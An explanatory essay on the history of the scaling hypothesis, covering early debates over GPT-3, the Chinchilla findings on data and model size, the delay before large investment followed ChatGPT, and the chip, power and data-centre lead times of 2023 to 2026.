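*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, contains the best-known argument that small falls in loss matter. A model first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then which words go together. These early lessons are easy and reduce the loss a lot, while later ones reduce it very little. One example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Gwern estimates that a model that always picks the right pronoun has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that guesses between "he" and "she", though any human reader would notice the difference at once. Keeping track of who is dead, or where an argument is going, affects the average loss even less. The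 abilities a model gains during the last small reductions in loss might therefore include most of what people call intelligence.

Gwern admits that this argument had long felt like a magic trick, because even if perfect prediction requires understanding, reaching it might take more text than exists or a different kind of network. Gwern had also expected the next big model to have about 100 billion parameters, and suspected from other large models that the scaling curves were starting to flatten. GPT-3 was larger than Gwern had expected, and the curves had not flattened.

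The essay overstates one result when it says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits and the second is in nats, the unit of the formulas above. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was about a quarter. If anything, this helps the argument, since a fall of only a quarter produced a large change in behaviour. The error also shows how loosely even the most careful enthusiasts could connect loss to ability in 2020.

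### GPT-3 and its first readers

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020) introduced GPT-3. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, OpenAI gave the model a prompt with a few solved examples of a task and an unsolved one to complete, without retraining it. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), overall accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose faster when the prompt contained examples. GPT-3 beat systems trained specifically for some tasks with many more examples, but it did not do so on others, including the SuperGLUE collection of language tests.

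Many researchers were unimpressed by the GPT-3 paper. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Gwern recalls that people scoffed at the waste of training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains. Gwern sums up the consensus with the title of a blog post, "GPT-3: a disappointing paper".

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and ran a chatbot built on it, but objected that GPT-3 was simply a larger GPT-2. Other groups had already gone from 1.5 billion parameters to 8, 11 and 17 billion, so in nostalgebraist's view everyone already knew that bigger transformers were better. The claims about learning from examples also seemed exaggerated to nostalgebraist. On SuperGLUE, one example in the prompt helped, but further examples added little. For arithmetic, the GPT-3 team supplied 50 solved problems, and nostalgebraist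 asked what anyone could learn from the fiftieth that wasn't clear from the first 49. Nostalgebraist also argued that a practitioner with a real task would do better to spend a few days collecting data and retraining a much smaller model.

Readers disagreed in the comments. One said OpenAI had predicted that scale would bring more general abilities and had now confirmed it. Another listed tasks, including arithmetic, on which performance stayed nearly flat until about 7 or 13 billion parameters and then improved quickly. The same commenter complained that nostalgebraist found the results unsurprising without having predicted any of them. nostalgebraist thought most of the bumps in performance were noise. One test that had seemed hopeless asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Matt Brockman later closed half the gap on it just by rewording the prompt.

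Nostalgebraist later stood by most of the criticism but admitted to one mistake. Nostalgebraist had thought it obvious that nobody would use prompting in practice, and was completely surprised when OpenAI decided to sell access to GPT-3 on that basis. Nostalgebraist had judged accuracy well enough but overlooked how much millions of people would value not having to prepare any data.

The same writer, signing as nost, later stated the disagreement more precisely in the draft *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). nost accepted that the loss would keep falling and that perfect text prediction would require a large share of human abilities, but doubted that models get smarter fast enough per tenfold increase in compute for any of this to matter soon. On most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 had done about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller that had been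 retrained for each task. Nobody could tell from the published scores whether the prompts were hiding most of what GPT-3 could do or most of its extra size was wasted.

This was the best of the sceptical arguments, and it has held up only in part. Developers found better ways to draw on what large models had learned. But some of the later progress in mathematics came from training models to reason at length, not from size alone.

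Opinion shifted within months. By the end of 2020, the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award at a leading conference. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at an October 2020 workshop held by OpenAI and Stanford University found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from more parameters and data, and that several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

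### Meaning, harm and the brain

Other doubts were theoretical and had little to do with benchmarks. In a 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning links words to things outside the text. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to impersonate one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

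Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals", and it did not give a sensible answer. GPT-3, which was public before their paper appeared, got every two-digit addition right in OpenAI's tests and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. Their argument thus almost immediately proved a poor forecast of what text predictors would fail to do, though no test score can refute it as a claim about what understanding is. In a 2022 survey, researchers split almost evenly over whether language models can understand language.

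A different argument, from harm and expense, was mostly about whether anyone should build such models. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues objected to the energy use, the prejudices in uncurated web text, and the research that the field neglected. More capable models don't refute these objections. The energy use was modest at first. Google researchers estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, roughly what 120 American homes use in a year. The worry about fluent text that is false or prejudiced was fair, and later models produced many examples.

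A last group expected intelligence to need several specialised parts, as the brain seems to have. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and three colleagues set out this programme in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), with sections on memory, attention, imagination and planning. Nothing known in 2017 counted against this view, and networks of the time were bad at all of these abilities except perhaps attention. In 2020 the view became harder to defend as a reason for not trying to scale, because GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt even though nobody had built a module for that.

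### What Google and DeepMind believed

Google and DeepMind had far more money and hardware than OpenAI. In 2020, Gwern asked why neither had made GPT-3 and concluded that they lacked "the courage of their convictions". He argued that Google Brain, the company's main AI research group, was too practical to gamble on something so speculative. It did build some enormous models, but mainly because they might improve Google Translate. DeepMind, in his view, thought scaling was worthwhile only after someone had found the right algorithm for each part of the problem. It would then spend generously, as it had for Go. OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind using that approach, so it had less to lose by betting everything on scaling.

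Gwern points out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 used only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero. The transformer had been in print since June 2017, so a model trained with something like half of GPT-3's compute was feasible by late 2017, if one ignores how unproven the architecture was outside translation. On that assumption, the recognition lag at OpenAI was at most about two and a half years.

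The account of Google's beliefs is too simple, though. A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* pointed out that Google had spent half a year in 2019 building T5, a transformer eight times the size of GPT-2, and had concluded that size was a key to progress. The commenter expected a trillion-parameter model from Google within the year. Google published one, the Switch Transformer, in January 2021. It sends each token through only a small part of the network, so its parameter count isn't comparable with GPT-3's, but Google would not have built it if it had been indifferent to scale.

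Gwern's evidence from DeepMind holds up better. DeepMind had published no comparable language model by October 2020, and Hassabis and his colleagues had said in print that they preferred brain-like parts. But Gwern also thought that the rivals were too committed to their views to change course before it was too late, and that an arms race was unlikely. DeepMind published the 280-billion-parameter Gopher in December 2021, and Google followed with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM in April 2022. Two years after the original discussion, a commenter replied that both laboratories had "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020. The commenter thought DeepMind had moved fairly quickly, judging by when work on Gopher had apparently begun, and Google Brain perhaps more slowly.

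Gopher also provided some evidence for the doubters' view. It beat earlier models on most tasks, with the largest gains in reading comprehension and fact-checking, but DeepMind reported that scale had helped much less with logic and mathematics.

### A survey of the field in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers directly, which is safer than inferring their views from the arguments of a few bloggers. The survey ran in May and June 2022 and covered people who had published at least two recent papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language. Respondents also guessed how many of the others would agree.

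About 17 per cent of respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. On average, respondents guessed that about 47 per cent would agree.

Two years after GPT-3, and weeks after PaLM, only a small minority of researchers in the field believed in scale, but the field thought nearly half did. Gwern had complained that May that opponents of scaling saw themselves as an oppressed minority when they were the great majority, and the survey supports this. The misperception may have slowed recognition, because a sceptic who thinks that half the field already believes in scaling has little reason to expect that the idea is underrated.

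However, the statement was very strong, and a researcher could reject it and still think that a model ten times the size of GPT-3 would be an excellent investment. Narrow majorities in the same survey regarded recent large models as significant steps towards artificial general intelligence. Only about 5 per cent of those eligible responded (327 people), and 73 per cent of respondents worked in universities, where few people could have trained a large model whatever they believed.

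### Too little data

Believers in the scaling hypothesis were also wrong about how to divide compute between model size and data, and they wasted a lot of it as a result. From their fits, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and give it only about twice the data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

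In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a study that overturned the earlier view that parameters should grow faster than data. They trained over 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens and found that the two should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they used roughly the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, including a broad exam of school and professional subjects, where it scored over 67 per cent against Gopher's 60.

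| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6 × N × D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

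Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula with a floor below which no model can go:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

For GPT-3 the parameter term is 0.06 and the data term is 0.25, so the shortage of data added about four times as much to its loss as the shortage of parameters. By the same formula, a model with about 32 billion parameters and 650 billion tokens would have matched GPT-3's loss with 40 per cent of the training compute, and would have been much cheaper to run.

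Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the OpenAI team's error on the training schedule. Corrections to a network should get smaller towards the end of training, but the earlier study had used the same schedule for short runs as for long ones, which made short runs look worse than they were. Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results in 2024 and found that other things mattered more, including a warm-up period that was too long for small models and a failure to count the arithmetic in the last layer. Nobody noticed the effect of these small technical choices for two years, while several laboratories spent millions of dollars following the earlier study's advice.

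The scaling programme itself therefore had unused potential, equivalent to about two and a half times as much compute for a model like GPT-3. Even the people most convinced of the value of scale overlooked it.

### Whether the doubt was reasonable

The case against the doubters is that scaling was worth trying even if nobody knew it would work. A laboratory with DeepMind's budget only had to think it had a fair chance. Training GPT-3 cost a few million dollars, little compared with what the big companies spent on research, and the possible gain was enormous. A sceptic could also have started with models as tiny as the smallest in the scaling study and scaled up by a factor of ten at a time, stopping if the curve bent. Few critics named a size at which they expected it to bend. Gwern's angriest complaint is that experts who had predicted failure for years never said what result would change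 their minds.

In the doubters' defence, the published evidence measured loss, and nobody knew how loss translated into ability. Gwern concedes that, as far as he knew, no one had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively. Returns looked worse for language than for anything else Baidu had measured, and OpenAI's own paper forecast trouble within about a factor of three of GPT-3's compute. Survivorship bias also applies, since many other ideas seemed to deserve a few million dollars in 2018.

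Whether the doubt was reasonable seems to depend on who held it and when. Until the end of 2019 it was a fair judgement that turned out to be wrong, and a university researcher with a handful of graphics cards could hardly have acted on the opposite view. Doubt was much harder to defend at a rich laboratory after January 2020, when the laboratory had a scaling formula it could test cheaply, and harder still after GPT-3 confirmed the formula that May. By that reckoning, Google and DeepMind lost at most about two years to unreasonable doubt, and they spent some of that time building Gopher and PaLM.

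## The gap between GPT-3 and the spending that followed ChatGPT, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. On 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on a later model from the same family. For most of the time in between, big technology companies spent little on language models by their own standards. They spent much more soon after ChatGPT's release.

Two people who took GPT-3 more seriously than almost anyone else made opposite forecasts in 2020. Andy Jones expected it to trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen wrote that it was unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Both believed there was a huge amount of slack and disagreed only about how people would react to it.

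### Whether the money was there

*Are we in an AI overhang?* puts the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million for compute. Jones added perhaps $10 million for labour, based on the author list and the size of OpenAI. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and development, and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets such as data centres. Their combined spending was around $120 billion a year, which Jones rounded down to $100 billion. GPT-3's estimated total of $15 million would have been 0.015 per cent of that.

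At the same unit price, 100 times the compute would cost $500 million. Jones allowed for a cost of $1 billion or more, which was only 1 per cent of what three companies spent in a year. Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from the market. On these figures, the companies already had the money, and their executives only had to start asking how soon language models would turn a profit instead of treating them as interesting research.

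The estimate has held up well, although the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's next big model, depends on what is counted. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculates $800 million for buying the hardware, or $40 million for only the electricity and the value the hardware lost during training.

The two figures can be roughly reconciled. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value each year as better ones appear. After nearly two years on the market, chips would have kept a little over half their value, so $800 million of hardware was worth about $420 million when training began. A 95-day run uses up about 8 per cent of that, or $35 million, and electricity adds a few million more.

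Jones's $1 billion is therefore close to the price of buying the chips, and far above the cost to a company with plenty of other work for them afterwards, such as Google or Microsoft. OpenAI lacked that much other work, and could hardly have built GPT-4 without a partner that owned data centres. In 2020, Gwern guessed that models with trillions of parameters would need thousands of chips and a budget of $10 million to $100 million. GPT-4's $40 million falls within that range.

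### Whether Nvidia could have supplied the chips

Jones also listed seven possible reasons why money might not be enough, of which the supply of chips was the most serious. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had used about 500 years of work by a single V100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip at the time. Doing that work in one year would take 500 chips at $10,000 each, or $5 million, which Jones put at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. A model with 100 times the compute would then take a whole quarter's output, and several companies attempting one at the same time would exhaust the supply.

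The 1 per cent figure was too high. Nvidia (2020) reported data-centre revenue of $1.14 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2020, the latest figure available when Jones was writing in July. GPT-3's $5 million was 0.44 per cent of that, so the larger model would have cost 44 per cent of a quarter's data-centre revenue. Nvidia reported $1.75 billion for the following quarter, which would lower the larger model's share to 29 per cent. But much of the increase came from Mellanox, a networking-equipment maker that Nvidia had just bought. Without Mellanox, the share is about 41 per cent.

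The assumption that training would last a year matters more than the error in the percentage. If the projects were to appear within months, they couldn't spend a year in training. Finishing in three months would take four times as many chips, worth $2 billion, or nearly two quarters of Nvidia's data-centre sales. OpenAI itself trained faster than Jones assumed. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large AI systems, lists 10,000 V100s for GPT-3. If the job took 500 chip-years, as Jones estimated, 10,000 chips would have finished it in about 18 days, but would have cost $100 million to buy.

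One determined customer might still have obtained enough chips by some time in 2021, but several could not have, at least from Nvidia. Google was in a better position because it designed its own AI chips, called TPUs.

### The other constraints

None of the other six looks capable of delaying a project for three years. Jones worried that the scaling laws might break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, as OpenAI's paper had suggested. Training GPT-4 took roughly 240,000. By then, DeepMind had shown that developers should train a model of a given size on far more text.

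Jones estimated that the amount of training text a model needs grows with the square root of compute. By that estimate, a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need 10 trillion tokens, and Jones thought the world's 130 million books would more than cover it. Under DeepMind's later ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with only 100 times GPT-3's compute needs about 10 trillion. Developers therefore needed more text sooner than Jones expected, but they could meet the need. According to unconfirmed reports, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats.

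Running a larger model would cost less than Jones feared. GPT-3 could produce about 500 pages for a dollar, and Jones assumed that a version 1,000 times larger would cost $2 a page. But the running cost depends on the number of parameters, and a developer who used 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute and followed DeepMind's ratio would build a model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, only nine times as many as GPT-3. On the same hardware, a page would cost about 2 cents.

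Two of the constraints were engineering problems. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the computation needed by the standard method grows with the square of that number. Nobody knew whether 500,000 chips could work together on one model. Jones expected both problems to be solved, but thought this might not happen within months. Faster chips later made clusters that large unnecessary, and GPT-4 used about 25,000 chips.

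The last constraint was competition. A trained model has no patent protection, so if many companies built one, they might all make little profit. Jones doubted this would deter anyone while there was so much human work to replace.

Jones wrote that three of the seven problems (chips, networking and the length of text) might take longer than a few months to solve. The essay's details therefore implied a later date than its headline claim did.

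### How Jones's forecast turned out

Nine months later, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed, called the essay shrill, and regretted not making more concrete predictions. Jones still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within the next 18 months, but thought one 100 times larger was very unlikely by then.

GPT-3 had changed Jones's mind enormously, and Jones attributed the mistake to assuming that this extreme reaction was fairly typical. Jones knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to start a career in AI safety, even among people who might have been expected to. Jones still thought the slack was there, but persuading the people with the budgets was much harder than expected. In terms of the four dates, Jones had taken one outsider's belief as a sign that commitment was near.

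The figures in *Compute-intensive models* show when developers reached the sizes that Jones had in mind.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 2 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
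| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 159 |

(DeepMind's own count for Gopher, used here, is somewhat higher than the 6 × N × D estimate.)

PaLM came close to ten times GPT-3's compute in April 2022. GPT-4 is the first model known to have exceeded ten times, almost 34 months after GPT-3. Gemini Ultra exceeded 100 times after 42 months, though GPT-4 may have done so earlier. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's compute, and the estimate ranges from 26 to 140 times GPT-3's. Either way, projects that Jones expected within months took around three years.

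Extending the trend in training compute would have given a better forecast. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have arrived between April and September 2023. This estimate uses some hindsight, because the growth rate comes partly from the models it is meant to predict. Using only data from before GPT-3 widens the range of growth rates to between 3.2 and 6.9 times a year. The predicted date then falls between October 2022 and May 2024, a range that still includes Gemini Ultra.

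Developers fell behind the trend of fourfold annual growth in compute for a while. On that trend, the largest model of December 2021 should have had about eight times GPT-3's compute, but Gopher had only twice as much. PaLM was still somewhat short in April 2022, and GPT-4 then made up the difference. If late recognition slowed the growth in model size, it delayed the leading developers by perhaps a year.

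### How Gwern's forecast turned out

Gwern had suggested watching whether organisations beyond the usual handful would start to build very large models. By 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, nobody had published an ordinary language model with even a tenth of GPT-3's parameters.

According to *Compute-intensive models*, AI21 Labs in Israel matched GPT-3's compute in August 2021, and the Chinese company Inspur did so that October. Tsinghua University, the German company Aleph Alpha, Meta and an international volunteer project called BigScience did the same in 2022. Including two models from Google, at least eight language models published before ChatGPT used between 1.0 and 1.2 times the compute of GPT-3.

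These models are strikingly close in size. The organisations that built them had accepted that a model of GPT-3's size was worth having, but most of them were copying it, and a race would have produced a wider range of sizes. Gwern's forecast was therefore right for about two and a half years, and then badly wrong. Epoch AI counted 21 models above 10²³ FLOP published in 2022 and 42 in 2023. In 2025 Gwern added the note "Roughly, yes" to the passage about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

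Gwern had also asked in 2020 whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into spending heavily on science. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* later called ChatGPT the Sputnik moment. In May 2022 Gwern predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and afterwards called this the most important wrong prediction in the essay. Gwern's excuse is that such moments can't be predicted, and that nobody inside or outside OpenAI realised how popular a slightly better model with a convenient web page would be. This seems fair about the date. But the 2020 forecast rested on the belief that rivals were too stubborn to change course in time, and they did so within weeks once they saw that the public wanted the product.

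### Developers committed before investors did

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, ten months before GPT-3, and began supplying its computing power. By May 2020, Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent the previous two years rebuilding its software and designing another supercomputer with Microsoft. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had been a test run for that system a year earlier.

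OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT's release. If the run took 90 to 100 days, as the leaked figures suggest, it began around May. So the two companies had set aside hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars before most of the public had used a language model. Google had done something similar on a smaller scale, training PaLM on 6,144 of its TPUs.

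Investors as a group came later, though some startups did raise money in this period. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. But about $500 million of the 2022 round came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who also funded work on long-term risks from AI, so the round is poor evidence of what ordinary investors believed. In May 2022 Gwern thought venture capital was "shutting down for a while" and congratulated Anthropic on raising its money in time.

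ChatGPT had a million users within five days. On 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after its release, Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, which news reports put at $10 billion, ten times its 2019 investment. Inflection AI, a chatbot startup, raised $1.3 billion in June. Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion in September, and Google promised it up to $2 billion in October. The much larger rise in capital expenditure on data centres came later. The large sums followed the public proof quickly, as they had with AlexNet, which led to an auction within about two months.

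Google reacted even sooner. In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and moved teams to new AI products. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. In April, it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. According to Gwern, chief executive Sundar Pichai ordered the merger so that DeepMind would focus on a ChatGPT competitor, which became Gemini.

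### How much of the delay was ordinary building time

Large models take a long time to build even when nobody doubts their value. OpenAI says it began work on its new system in about early 2021, so any hesitation after GPT-3 could have lasted at most about ten months. It spent the rest of the time until GPT-4's launch on preparation, about three months of training, and seven months of testing.

Epoch AI suggests that growth in training compute slowed because developers began to need large, purpose-built clusters. Before about 2018, AI experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could expand quickly by using more of it. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP, they had to build the clusters first. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, but if it's right, the spare computing power that was easiest to use had run out before GPT-3 existed. Chips were also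 scarce during the pandemic. Gwern wrote in May 2022 that many people had never managed to get an A100, a chip Nvidia had launched two years earlier.

Building time explains much less at Google. PaLM occupied its 6,144 TPUs for the equivalent of 57 days. If Google had kept the same chips on one model for a year, they would have delivered about 50 times GPT-3's compute, which is most of what GPT-4 used. It wouldn't be sensible for a laboratory to train one model for that long, since better chips and methods would overtake it. But Google could also have assigned more chips, as it did for Gemini Ultra, which *Compute-intensive models* lists with 57,000. Gemini Ultra came out only a year after the alarm over ChatGPT.

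### Disbelief among people with budgets

Strong doubt among researchers can't fully explain the gap, because by late 2021 several laboratories had built their own versions of GPT-3. By then, doubt about whether anyone would pay for a bigger model mattered more. A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* wondered how many people at Google could sign a cheque for $15 million. At least one of them would have to believe in a large market, and the commenter wasn't sure such a market existed.

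Another commenter asked whether it was more than 30 per cent likely that Google was right to hold back for the next five years or so, because existing AI might be good enough for practical uses. The reply was that the chance was 30 per cent or more, but that it would be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the other 70 per cent, given the chance to be first with a technology worth a trillion.

The reply works only if the executives would have accepted the 70 per cent. They needn't have been very optimistic, because even a 1 per cent chance at a $1 trillion prize would be worth $10 billion on average. But someone who thought the whole market for text generation was worth a few hundred million dollars would have refused however good the odds. Jones had called GPT-3 the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value, but before ChatGPT very few people who controlled large budgets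 saw that value.

A third comparison in the same discussion was with electric cars. For years almost everyone in the car industry accepted that they were the future, but the established manufacturers were slow to switch because that future always seemed far enough away for a small research programme to be enough.

### The missing product

GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued whatever text it received. Given a question, it might produce an answer or a list of similar questions, so users had to learn how to phrase a prompt. For the first year and a half, OpenAI gave access mainly to programmers who had applied for it.

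OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, which it published in January 2022. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

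Tuning the full-size model took only 60 petaflop/s-days, 1.65 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. At Jones's price of about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, that would cost about $60,000. Researchers had published the basic method of learning from human preferences in 2017, and OpenAI had applied it to summaries of text by September 2020. So a much more useful GPT-3 was probably feasible in 2020, more than a year before anyone made one. Of everything that people left unused in these years, this may be the clearest oversight, because the tuning was so cheap.

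Tuning alone wasn't enough to cause a boom, since OpenAI sold access to its tuned models throughout 2022 without one. GPT-3.5 had finished training early that year, and ChatGPT added some further tuning for conversation and a free web page that anyone could use. Public interest rose sharply even though the underlying model had hardly changed. Investors had seen impressive samples for two years, and now they had evidence of demand. The arrival of a product seems to have mattered more to them than any new fact about scaling.

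### Google's caution

Google published a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, before GPT-3 existed. According to Epoch AI, Meena was the first language model to use more than 10²³ FLOP. Google announced its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. LaMDA was designed for conversation, the use that later made ChatGPT famous, and could look up facts in outside sources. It had 137 billion parameters, which made it roughly the size of GPT-3, and Google trained it for 58 days on 1,024 TPUs, using 1.13 times GPT-3's compute.

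Google didn't let the public use either of them freely. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of their engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for a wider release, and that executives turned them down, at least once on the grounds that the chatbot didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 to found Character.AI, a chatbot startup. *Compute-intensive models* lists Gopher, LaMDA and PaLM as unreleased, along with Parti, an image generator that Google said it was withholding until it had more safeguards.

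Large companies had some reason to be cautious about releasing chatbots. Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, in November 2022 and withdrew it after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later and also produced false statements, but OpenAI was a small company with less of a reputation to lose. In February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error. A chatbot that answers questions directly might also give Google fewer chances to show advertisements next to search results.

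Caution about releasing a product can also limit the size of the next model, since a company that doesn't plan to sell a model has less reason to build one ten times larger. That would explain why Google's spending rose so abruptly once ChatGPT had made waiting riskier than releasing something imperfect. Google's "code red" came two years and seven months after GPT-3 was published, which is the longest recognition lag one could fairly attribute to the company. But it built LaMDA and PaLM during that time, so its researchers had recognised the potential well before its management was willing to act on it.

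## How quickly money became computing capacity, 2023 to 2026

During 2023 the largest technology companies decided to spend heavily on language models. They then had to wait for chips, data centers, and electricity. The wait was short where other industries already had factories or power lines that AI companies could take over, and lasted several years elsewhere.

### From an order to a working cluster

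A fab, or chip factory, prints the circuits of an AI processor on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips so that data reaches the processor quickly. Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. The buyer then installs thousands of these units in a data centre.

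The lead times below come mostly from Epoch AI, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, and *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

| Step | Wait if capacity exists | Wait for new capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Processors and memory | About 6 months from order to delivery | 2 years to upgrade a fab, 2 to 5 to build one |
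| Packaging | Part of the same 6 months | About a year, judging by how soon a shortage in 2023 eased |
| Data-centre building | Hours or days, for a buyer who rents | 1 to 2 years, or about 2 for a gigawatt |
| Power | None, if the site has a connection | 2 to 3 years for a power plant, over 5 to connect a large one to the grid |
| Installation | A few weeks to 3 months | |

Most of these steps run in parallel. A company can order chips while builders pour concrete and engineers arrange the power, and the fabs make processors and memory at the same time. Only packaging and installation have to wait for what comes before them. So, roughly,

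total wait = longest of (chips, building, power) + installation

A one-gigawatt site with its own power plant might take two and a half years for the power plus three months for installation, if the other work happens in parallel. Doing everything in sequence would take more than five years. Chips account for 60 to 70 per cent of a data centre's cost and lose their value within a few years, so a company would much rather have a building stand empty until the chips arrive than have chips sit unused.

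Individual projects vary widely around these averages. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a cluster of over 100,000 chips in Tennessee, in 122 days. Meta expects to take four or five years to build Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts.

The slowest step also changed over this period. According to CNAS, packaging held back chip production in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 the most common constraint was power for data centres, and in 2026 it was the production of the chips themselves.

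### What AI companies could take over from other industries

In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman attributes the speed of the build-out to slack that existed before ChatGPT. Manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories can switch to a new design fairly easily. A vast amount of text was already digital, and most office work already took place on computers, so customers could start using AI without buying new equipment.

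The chip industry had a lot of existing capacity that could be shifted to AI. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold about 1.3 million AI chips in 2023, equal to a little over 1 per cent of the number of graphics chips sold. AI chips' share of factory capacity was larger, because each uses far more silicon than a typical gaming chip. Even in 2025, Epoch AI found, the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of advanced processor manufacturing. They could therefore get more processors by outbidding smartphone makers for places on existing production lines. For a time, they could get more ordinary memory in the same way.

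Digitised text was even easier to redirect, because copying it takes nothing away from its other users. There was also some spare electrical capacity. Data-centre builders had spent two decades taking over electrical connections from closed steel mills and car factories, and Google's first data centre of its own stood near a former aluminium plant. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* also cites a Duke University study that found American power lines have 76 gigawatts of spare capacity for data centres willing to cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. This capacity exists because grids have to be large enough for the hottest afternoons and are partly idle the rest of the time.

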